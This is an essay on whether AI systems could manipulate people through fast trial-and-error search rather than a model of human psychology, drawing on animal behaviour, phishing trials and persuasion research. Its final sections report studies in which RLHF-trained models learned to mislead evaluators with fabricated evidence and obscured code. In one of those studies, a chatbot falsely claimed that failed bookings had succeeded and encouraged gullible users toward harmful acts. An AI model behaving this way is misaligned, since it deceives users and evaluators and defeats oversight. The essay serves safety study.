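# Can a fast-adapting AI system outrun human distrust without a model of people?

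## What would it mean to deceive people by speed alone?

Manipulation is one of the older concerns in AI safety, the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not harm people. A system might get people to believe or do things that they would reject if they understood what was happening. But people learn from being manipulated. Someone who loses money to a false message is harder to fool with it again, and may well warn others. When manipulation goes on for months, both sides therefore adapt, and the outcome could depend on how fast each adapts as well as on how well the manipulator understands its victims.

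One proposal for making manipulation harder is to design AI systems without knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs that work without "human models", meaning parts of a system that learn or imitate how people think and judge. An example is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. They argue that a good psychological model makes it much easier for an AI to hide its intentions, break into secure systems and manipulate people, because it can use the model to infer which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

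In the main example, which involves no malice, a system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows only about transit, the design looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system also knows what inspectors like, the design may look good because it suits them, and the inspection is no longer an independent check.

The objection is that a fast enough search can deceive people without a model of them. If a system tries enough variants and keeps the ones people approve, it will end up with some that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede a version of this, which they call "outer-loop" optimisation. If engineers repeatedly reject designs that look flawed, debug the system and run it again, its outputs drift towards ones that get past the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this the lesser worry, partly because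 a system with a human model optimises against people's judgement far more often than engineers repeat their loop. That reason depends on the loop being slow. If an automated process repeats it thousands of times a day, the difference in frequency shrinks, and their remaining argument is that a search without a model cannot target specific weaknesses in people's judgement.

### Exploits, searches and models

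An *exploit* here is a message or behaviour that gets people to believe or do what they would reject if they understood it. A *fixed exploit* is one that the sender uses unchanged, however people respond. *Blind search* means trying variants and keeping those that work, without representing why they work or what the target believes. A *blind exploit* is one found this way. A *repertoire* is a stock of different exploits that a sender can use in turn. *Wear-out* is the fall in an exploit's success as people learn from encountering it.

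A *model of the target* is an internal representation that predicts how a person will respond, even to things the system has not tried. A record of past successes doesn't qualify, because it can't predict the response to a new message. The distinction is not sharp. A program that has learned that short headlines containing a number draw clicks, and uses this to rank untested headlines, already has a simple model of its readers. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them, so a system can learn parts of a human model without any engineer intending it.

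A scam letter that its sender never changes is a fixed exploit. Its writer may have understood the victims very well, but the letter cannot adapt to them, and it keeps making money only while it reaches people who have not yet learned about it.

An advertiser who shows several headlines to different parts of an audience and keeps the one with the most clicks is running a blind search. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the same process on a larger scale in streaming and social media, where companies refine the formats that hook users and drop those that don't, resulting in "survival of the most addictive". Nobody in that process has to know why a format is addictive. In the headline case, however, only the selection is blind, because the people who write the headlines know a good deal about other people.

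*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, is a cleaner example. It invades other spiders' webs, deceives the resident by vibrating the silk, and then attacks and eats it. Jackson and Wilcox (1993), in *Spider flexibly chooses aggressive mimicry signals for different prey*, concluded from observation and experiment that *Portia* first makes a variety of signals, then narrows to particular ones depending on how it feels or sees the prey react. Jackson and Nelson (2011), in *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana*, found the same "generate-and-test" method in an East African species, adding to earlier evidence from three others.

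The results can fit the victim closely. According to *Extended spider cognition*, jumping spiders that hunt this way provoke small orb-weavers into a full attack on prey that does not exist, but draw large, dangerous ones to the edge of the web with signals that do not set off an attack. Trial and error could produce this behaviour even if the hunter does not know what its victim believes.

*Portia* does not always search blindly. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review an experiment in which a spider on top of a tower could see two boxes, one containing lures made from prey spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. To reach the lures, it had to climb down, walk away from them and choose the correct one of two walkways. The experimenters emptied both boxes as soon as it left the tower. Each spider had one trial and no practice. Of 266 spiders, 251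 chose correctly, so they must have carried some representation of where the prey had been.

Cross and colleagues use a similar scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Darwinian" creatures have solutions built in by natural selection, "Skinnerian" creatures find them by trial and error during their own lives, and "Popperian" creatures work them out before acting. Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian. But representing a route is different from representing how another spider will interpret a tremor in its web. The same animal can plan its path and search blindly for its signals, and there is no obvious reason why an AI system could not also combine planning with blind search.

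A con artist uses a model of the target to choose what to say. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) gives an honest example of this technique. Barbara thinks that her friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so outright. She remarks instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, which Andy will accept, and leaves him to draw the conclusion. A con artist does the same with a false conclusion, and a good enough model can make it work the first time, even on a victim they have just met. A blind search fails on the way to succeeding, and each failure gives somebody a chance to notice and warn others, so having a model reduces the risk of detection as well as saving time.

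Outward behaviour often doesn't show whether a system is modelling people or only adapting quickly through trial and error. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) point out in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* that simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour in animals as well as planning or mindreading can. They also reject a blanket preference for the simpler explanation. Adjusting to an audience therefore doesn't establish whether an AI system models that audience. A better test is how well it does on its first attempt with an unfamiliar kind of person or message, where past trials are little help.

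### What people bring to the contest

Sperber and colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mental checks people apply to what others tell them and to who is telling them. They describe it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but still casually monitor where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone moves erratically.

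Some of these checks are about whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means well by the audience. Others are about the content, mainly whether it coheres with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that checking for coherence takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind. When the new claim clashes with them, the listener has to trust the source less or give up a belief.

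Researchers disagree about how often these checks run. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people statements about the supposed meanings of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt needed extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether the statements were true. They cite a study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), which used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. If they are right, people are least vigilant when a message seems not to matter, and would apply little vigilance to an exploit made of small, apparently trivial steps.

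People who have been deceived may learn *specific distrust*, which means rejecting one exploit or its close copies, or *general distrust*, which means rejecting a whole class of messages or sources, including variants they have not yet seen. Sperber and colleagues note that judging each informant topic by topic takes effort, so people commonly fall back on overall impressions of a person. These impressions are crude, but they let people apply what they learned from one deception to many later messages. A sender who can produce a thousand new wordings loses almost nothing when people reject one wording, but a great deal when they stop listening to the sender. The drawback of general distrust is that people also reject honest messages.

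A blind search may also have an advantage against people who look for a motive. According to Sperber and colleagues, vigilance against deception involves reading intentions, such as recognizing that a speaker believes one thing and wants the listener to believe another. A blind exploit may have no such intention behind it, so a person who looks for one could end up reassured.

### Running to stay in place

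Evolutionary biology has a theory of contests in which both sides keep changing. It goes back to Leigh Van Valen's 1973 paper *A New Evolutionary Law*. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long intervals. An old group is apparently no safer from extinction than a young one.

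Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. An improvement in one makes life harder for another, so all must keep evolving to hold their position. He named this after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the law about extinction is controversial and that researchers have questioned the fossil evidence, but that the idea of perpetual mutual adaptation remains influential. *Red Queen dynamics* here means a contest in which each side must keep changing to hold its position against the other.

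Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes:

- In the *fluctuating* mode, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, rare types escape and become common in their turn, and the frequencies go round in delayed cycles. The counterpart in deception would be a repertoire from which old tricks come back once few people remember them. Quick invention matters less here than how long people's memory lasts.
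- In the *escalatory* mode, both sides push along a single line, and the difference between them decides each encounter, as with the poison of *Taricha* newts and the resistance of the garter snakes that eat them. The quality of a forged voice against the listener's ability to detect it would be a contest of this kind.
- In the *chase* mode, there are many directions to move in. The victim evolves something new to get away and the exploiter closes the distance, as with the cones of lodgepole pines and the bills of the crossbills that feed on them. In deception the roles are reversed: the deceiver moves off into new forms and the public has to follow.

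None of these has to go on forever. An arms race can settle into a stable balance or drive one side extinct. The burden of defence can also change the mode. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved in the laboratory alongside a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity escalated for a long time, then gave way to fluctuation, apparently because the growing burden of resistance made further escalation harder for the bacteria. In soil, where nutrients are poor and resistance is a greater burden, the same pair went straight to fluctuation. General distrust is a burden too, so one might expect a public to stop short of the most suspicious attitude possible.

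Brockhurst and colleagues also expect sustained dynamics mainly where selection is about equally strong on both sides. Predators and prey often fail this condition, because losing kills the prey but only deprives the predator of a meal. How much a deceived person loses to a given exploit therefore matters, since someone who loses little has little reason to learn.

### Why steps are not speed

*Adaptation rate* means how much a party's success against its opponent improves per unit of time. It is easy to confuse with the number of steps the party takes. It depends on how many trials the party makes in a day, how much it learns from each, how far a lesson generalises beyond the original case, and how fast the lesson spreads to others on the same side. These factors roughly multiply, so a very low value for one can cancel a very high value for another.

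Suppose a program sends the residents of a town 1,000 messages a day, all asking for a fee in gift cards but each worded a little differently, and keeps the wordings that bring in money. At first, 2% of the messages succeed. After ten days and 10,000 trials, 3% do. On the tenth day, one victim works out what happened and posts a warning that no real office takes fees in gift cards. Half the residents see it and refuse every such request from then on, however it is worded. If those residents had been as easy to fool as the rest, the success rate falls to 1.5%, so a single warning more than undoes what the program gained from 10,000 trials.

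The result reverses if the warning reaches only a tenth of the residents, because success then falls only from 3% to 2.7% and the program stays ahead. It also stays ahead if everyone reads the warning but learns to reject only one wording out of thousands. The program's speed is the same in every version, but the residents' lesson differs in how widely it spreads and how far it generalises.

A trial that can only succeed or fail, and succeeds with probability p, yields on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. A trial that works half the time yields 1 bit, one that works 2% of the time yields about 0.14, and one that works once in 10,000 attempts yields about 0.0015. A blind search therefore learns almost nothing from each attempt when almost everyone refuses, so growing distrust slows the search as well as reducing its gains. Richer feedback weakens this effect.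 *Portia* can react to small movements well before its prey comes within reach, and a person who writes back to explain why a message looks suspicious tells the sender what to change.

### The claim that AI will out-adapt people

Hendrycks and colleagues make the boldest version of the general claim about speed, that AI systems could "adapt and therefore evolve unspeakably quickly compared with us". They argue that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. AI systems could evolve so quickly because processors keep getting faster, more computing power lets one system work with any number of others, and the systems could deliberately update themselves. The difference in speed of thought might be more like that between humans and plants than between humans and sloths. They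 ask the reader to imagine a new species of human that does not age, becomes 30% faster at thinking and acting each year, and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars. They add that an AI system could behave selfishly towards people without being aware of what a human is, which is close to the idea of harm without a model of people.

Fast processors and easy copying affect two parts of the adaptation rate, the number of trials and the spread of lessons. But a trial on a person is not over until that person has read the message and reacted, and a faster chip does not shorten that wait. A system can make up for the wait only by working on many people at once, and the argument does not establish how much it would learn from each trial or how widely its lessons would apply. People resist deception by learning and by warning each other, both far quicker than biological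 change. The argument includes no measurement of either. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare machines with human neurons and bodies, which are not getting faster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a threat that requires much less speed. It argues that incremental AI development, driven by current trends and incentives, could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, without a sudden leap or an openly hostile machine. Applied to deception, this would mean that an AI system need not be thousands of times faster than the public, because a small lead that people never closed might be enough. An argument from incentives does not settle whether that lead would last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progresses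 without interruption while humans gradually lose power. The equivalent assumption for deception would be that the system keeps finding new exploits and the public never learns to reject whole classes of them.

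## How fast do people learn to distrust?

People can become harder to fool in four ways, at very different speeds. Someone who catches a source misleading them may stop believing it within the hour. Employers can train their staff, which takes months. Anyone who recognises a deception can warn others within minutes. Over years, whole populations can change their institutions or habits, such as answering calls from strangers. Most of the field measurements concern phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software, because many companies send their own staff imitation phishing emails and record who falls for them.

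### Learning from being fooled

The fastest learning on record took only a few conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on it.

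When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Four exposed errors, in at most twenty minutes of conversation, had removed most of the assistant's influence. But participants distinguished only roughly between levels of reliability. In the first experiment, with 123 students, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between an assistant that was always wrong and one that was right half the time.

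People who were not given the correct answers did not learn to distrust the always-wrong assistant. It still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one, and the difference was not reliable.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also found that influence declined with experience. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The persuader was either another person, who was also paid for success, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants went along with Claude 46% of the time and with humans 35%. Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues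 link Claude's decline to participants finding out that it was unreliable.

Most research on AI persuasion can't show a change like this, because it measures each participant only once. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point and calls for studies that follow people over time. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes one such project, in which participants discussed a single topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks. The dataset includes measures of persuasion from every session, so researchers could use it to test whether resistance grows over weeks as well as minutes.

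The effect of persuasion can fade without people learning to distrust its source. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI had an effect of 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but only 1.9 points when researchers surveyed the same people again later. Those people may have been just as easy to persuade again. Fading also doesn't protect people who act at once, for example by sending money.

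Studies also find that feedback helps people recognise AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick the human-written text from a pair. Those who were told immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. At the start, participants had wrong ideas about AI-written text, including how rigid its style would be.

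Exposure alone may produce general distrust without any gain in discernment. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not tell news written by six AI models from news written by humans. Beyond about 30 items, their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake", which the paper attributes to fatigue. This evidence is shaky because the reported numbers are inconsistent. If 1,054 people each judged at least five items, there would be more than 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318.

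### Training

Two large randomised field trials suggest that phishing training, as employers usually run it, helps very little and can even backfire. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, its security staff sent imitation phishing to 19,789 employees, using ten different messages. In four of the five groups, employees who clicked on a link saw a page saying they had failed a test and giving advice in one of four formats. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

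On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of message mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Training cut failures on a weak message about a login account from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but it made no visible difference with the vacation notice, where between 30% and 32% of every group failed.

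Because of the error page, this trial also gives some evidence of how people learn from being fooled. Nobody told the control group about the deception, so the 1.7 points include the effect of finding out as well as the effect of the advice. They also reflect general distrust much more than distrust of a particular message, since nearly every round used a new one. An employee who fell for a fake traffic ticket might well have rejected the same ticket a month later, but that month's message was about the dress code. However, victims lose nothing by falling for an imitation, and they might learn more from a real loss.

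An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training made people easier to fool. It followed 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT for 15 months, during which each employee received eight imitation phishing emails. The company randomly chose half of them to see an advice page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155 in the other half, or roughly 4.6% of messages against 3.7%.

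Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. The trial also tested only voluntary training, which employees could close without reading.

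At the hospital, over half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one and did not finish, although they may have been more careful people to begin with. Only people who clicked got the lesson. About 10% clicked in a typical round, and many of the others clicked later. The share of employees who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. An attacker who keeps sending new messages can therefore fool most of an organisation within a year, even though most people ignore any given message.

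Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They sent more than 13,000 imitation emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 organisations over a year, and found that continuous training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. Ho and colleagues give a general reason to be cautious about falling failure rates. When one message catches 2% of people and another catches 31%, a study that happens to end with less effective messages will appear to show learning. Only a comparison with untrained people who receive the same messages can rule this out.

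Training aimed at AI persuasion may work better than training aimed at email. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI agent than people who did not. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

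People quickly lose whatever they learn from training. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores rose after training but returned to their old level within four to five months, and another in which the gain was gone after one month. At the hospital, employees who had taken the annual security course in the past month were no better at avoiding phishing than those who had not taken it for over a year.

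### Warnings passed between people

People who spot a deception can protect others much faster than they can be taught to spot the next one. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, the company gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of imitation phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate from these figures that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Fast reports matter because phishing campaigns are often short. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months of the trial.

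The reports also caught real attacks. During the last five months, the researchers searched for emails resembling those employees had reported and found 252 large phishing campaigns containing 28,830 emails.

A warning on the message itself worked far better than a lesson beforehand. The company divided its staff into three equal groups and sent them imitation emails. One group's emails had no banner, another's had a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious, and the third's had a banner that gave detailed reasons. The group without a banner performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for the short banner and 893 for the detailed one. The difference between the two banners was not reliable. Real emails carried no banners, so some employees may have learned to recognise the banner as a sign of a test, and the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

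The trial did not combine the two measures, but they complement each other. If early reports triggered a banner on everybody else's copy, an organisation could within minutes gain protection that months of training did not provide.

This kind of defence has two limits. First, many reports are false alarms, and of 7,191 real emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving specialists only about 1.5 a day to examine, but somebody has to build and run such a system, and most people outside large organisations have nothing like it. Second, a report about one email protects people only from similar emails. If every recipient got a different message, the company would have to recognise what the messages had in common before one person's report could help the next person.

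### Habits, and what they cost

General distrust is easiest to see in how Americans respond to calls from unknown numbers. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reports a survey of 10,211 US adults, of whom only 19% generally answered such calls. Another 67% didn't answer but checked for a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. A better script doesn't help a caller whom people reject before hearing a word, and the caller can't find out which script would have worked.

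The survey doesn't establish that deception caused this habit. Pew Research Center mentions the volume of automated calls, call-blocking software and daily routines as other possible reasons. Distrust plausibly explains part of it, since nine in ten of those surveyed thought that people at least sometimes impersonate others to steal personal information. People also have many chances to learn distrust. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports that 73% of US adults have experienced some kind of online scam or attack, and that most receive scam calls, texts or emails at least weekly.

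Response rates to phone polls give a rough idea of how fast people came to distrust callers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can political polls still be trusted?* (2012), Pew's response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, halving about every seven and a half years. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) reports that the rate held at about 9% for several years, then fell to 7% in 2017 and 6% in 2018, while automated calls surged to an estimated 3.4 billion a month. People also refuse surveys because they are busy or uninterested, so distrust can account for only part of the decline.

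This habit also hurts honest callers. A pollster's number looks like a telemarketer's, and call-blocking software has even mislabelled surveys for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as spam. Pew now conducts most of its US polling online, partly because phone surveys have become so expensive.

The harm was probably greater during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health workers phoned people to tell them they had been near someone infected. Lash, Donovan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties*, found that workers in North Carolina failed to reach 25% of the people on their lists in one county and 48% in another. The researchers suggest that people were reluctant to answer unknown numbers, but had no data on the reasons. CNN (2020) reports that 45% of the infected people whom tracers reached in New Jersey refused to give information,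 and that scam calls had made people warier of sharing personal details by phone.

Both sides adjusted to reduce the harm. Letting a caller leave a voicemail is an easy compromise, since the recipient can examine the message without dealing with a persuasive stranger in real time. North Carolina began to introduce a single caller identification number for the whole state so that people could recognise a genuine call. The number helps only as long as impostors can't display it too.

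### Deceptions that nobody discovers

All this learning depends on somebody noticing the deception. The participants who talked to an always-wrong assistant and never saw the correct answers were misled as much as those who did see them, but learned nothing from it. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that people overestimate their ability to spot fakes because they remember the ones they catch and don't notice the ones that fool them. If so, someone could see thousands of fakes and become more confident without taking any more care.

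People rarely discover even fairly crude deceptions. Lain and colleagues found that only 6% of untrained employees who did something dangerous in response to an imitation phishing email reported it immediately. Others may have realised later, so 6% is a lower bound on the share who discovered the deception.

A person with a 6% chance of noticing an exploit learns very slowly alone, but a group that pools its reports learns much faster. If each victim independently has a 6% chance of reporting the exploit, the probability that at least one of n victims reports it is 1 − 0.94ⁿ. That is about 50% for a dozen victims and 95% for fifty. An exploit that few victims notice can still be exposed quickly if it is used on many people who report to the same place.

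The calculation fails in two situations that matter for AI systems. In the first, each victim meets a different exploit, so nobody can tell that the reports belong together. In the second, the chance of discovery is close to zero, as it might be with a slanted recommendation or a false belief that never leads to a visible loss. Phishing usually leaves a trace, such as an emptied account, but someone whom a chatbot has talked into a worse pension may never see how the better one would have done.

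A blind search could drift towards deceptions that victims don't notice, even if it has no representation of whether they notice. If it keeps whatever continues to work, it will discard exploits that stop working, and the ones that victims never notice will last longest. None of the studies above tests this, but it follows from how the selection works.

### Are people trusting or wary to begin with?

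How much people need to learn before they distrust someone depends on how trusting they are at the start. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people normally presume others to be honest, without considering that they might be lying. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive, a claim that clashes with known facts or a warning from a third party. The presumption is sensible because most of what people say is honest, but it leaves them open to a deceiver who prompts no suspicion.

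The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors on *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues instead that people are wary by default and hard to persuade, particularly when a claim conflicts with what they believe or comes from an unfamiliar source. According to *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026), his evidence is that propaganda, advertising and religious campaigns have mostly failed to change people's minds. On this view, people resist a new exploit from the start, so they need not learn distrust from each deception.

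Maynard accepts that these defences work against other people but suggests that conversational AI fails to trigger them. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject usually knows something about it. Being patient and helpful takes a person effort, which suggests goodwill. An AI system is fluent and patient with almost no effort, whether or not what it says is true. It also has no visible interest in being believed, whereas a salesperson's commission puts customers on guard. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the system really has them, but they do not indicate what they would in a human.

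Maynard's argument concerns AI that developers intend to be useful, and he sets aside deliberate manipulation. Since training rewards whatever users prefer, a system could acquire these features without any model of why they win trust, which makes the hypothesis relevant to blind search. Maynard says the hypothesis hasn't yet been tested directly. The large persuasion study he relies on, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a static message written by one. He acknowledges that short-term changes in attitude don't show that people stopped being vigilant.

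Of the three positions, Levine's fits the AI experiments best. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the assistant from the early conversations, and relied on it less only once they had evidence that it was wrong. Long historical experience of mass persuasion supports Mercier's position. The study by Liu and colleagues also gives it some support, since quiz takers rejected most of the deceptive advice, even from Claude. However, they had been told in advance that the advice might not be helpful, and Levine's theory says that this sort of warning would make people suspicious.

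The phone surveys suggest that people's default level of trust differs between channels and can change with experience. The same public that doesn't answer unknown callers will take advice from an unfamiliar chatbot. A deceiver who moves to a new channel may therefore find people trusting again, whatever they have learned on other channels.

The evidence on Maynard's hypothesis is mixed. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, as one would expect if AI lowers people's guard. But the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues became less compliant with a deceptive AI over ten questions, though not with deceptive humans, so people were able to learn whatever defences the AI had bypassed at first. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated people might be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust their own judgement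 and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Jones and colleagues found instead that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best.

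## What have AI systems learned to do to people by trial and error?

To make chatbots helpful, AI companies train them partly on whether people like their answers. This is already a search for whatever people respond to well. It can also find answers that trick people into approving them, because those earn the same rating as answers that deserve approval.

### How training on approval works

OpenAI describes the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers take a model that has already learned to produce text and train it to imitate good answers. Then they give it prompts, rate its responses, and adjust it to make high-rated responses more likely. The rating can combine several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

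Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings reflect human judgement. Asking a person to rate every response would cost too much, so developers usually train a second program, a *reward model*, to imitate a limited set of human ratings, and use its scores instead. A reward model predicts how people will react to responses they have never seen, so it is a simple model of the target.

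Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- *R\** is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer.
- *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ is the rating that a person with limited time gives.
- *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ is the score that training uses, usually an imitation of *R*ʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ.

Training directly increases only *R*ᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ. If hurried people trust confident answers, the reward model will tend to score those answers highly, and the chatbot's answers will become more confident. No step in training checks whether the raters were right, so their approval can rise while *R\** does not change.

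A slight bias among raters can have a large effect when training repeatedly reinforces it. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in half its answers and is frank in the other half, and that people approve 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones. If each round of training shifts the odds in proportion to approval, the odds of flattery are multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time. After *n* rounds they are 1.2ⁿ to 1, so the chatbot flatters people 86% of the time after ten rounds and 97% of the time after twenty. Real training is more complicated, and developers include other signals partly to limit this drift.

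### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct solutions, so the researchers could check whether the answers and programs people approved were correct.

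The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, using three reward signals. For the questions, one reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This mimicked how people check code, since participants in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

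The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Share of all judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
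|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. People spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed signal caused the problem.

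Before training, the models also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they backed wrong answers with plausible statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, which wrong programs often passed. None of these tricks depended on who was judging. The evaluators' ratings played no part in the training, yet exploits that worked on a stand-in for them also worked on the evaluators, whom the system had never encountered.

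Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the programming model's internal activity. The detector they used is almost perfect at catching flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people on its own. That result would make sense if the model had no internal representation of deceiving anyone, but the detector may have been measuring the wrong thing.

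### Singling out the gullible

A model that learns from anonymous raters can find only tricks that work on average, but a chatbot that learns from its own users also has information about the person rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might do with that information. Other language models played all the users, writing their messages and deciding whether to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on these ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

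Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although the method explored only by random sampling. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, because the simulated users rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do.

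Few real people would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a minority of users rewarding it. The background information about these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when the background information did not call these users gullible.

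This complicates the idea of blind search, because training that kept whatever earned approval produced a rule about which kind of person would reward which kind of answer. By the definitions used here, that rule is a small model of the target, though nobody designed it. However, the experiment made the rule unusually easy to learn, because the background information marked the users whom the harmful behaviour would please. The signs of gullibility might be much fainter in real conversations.

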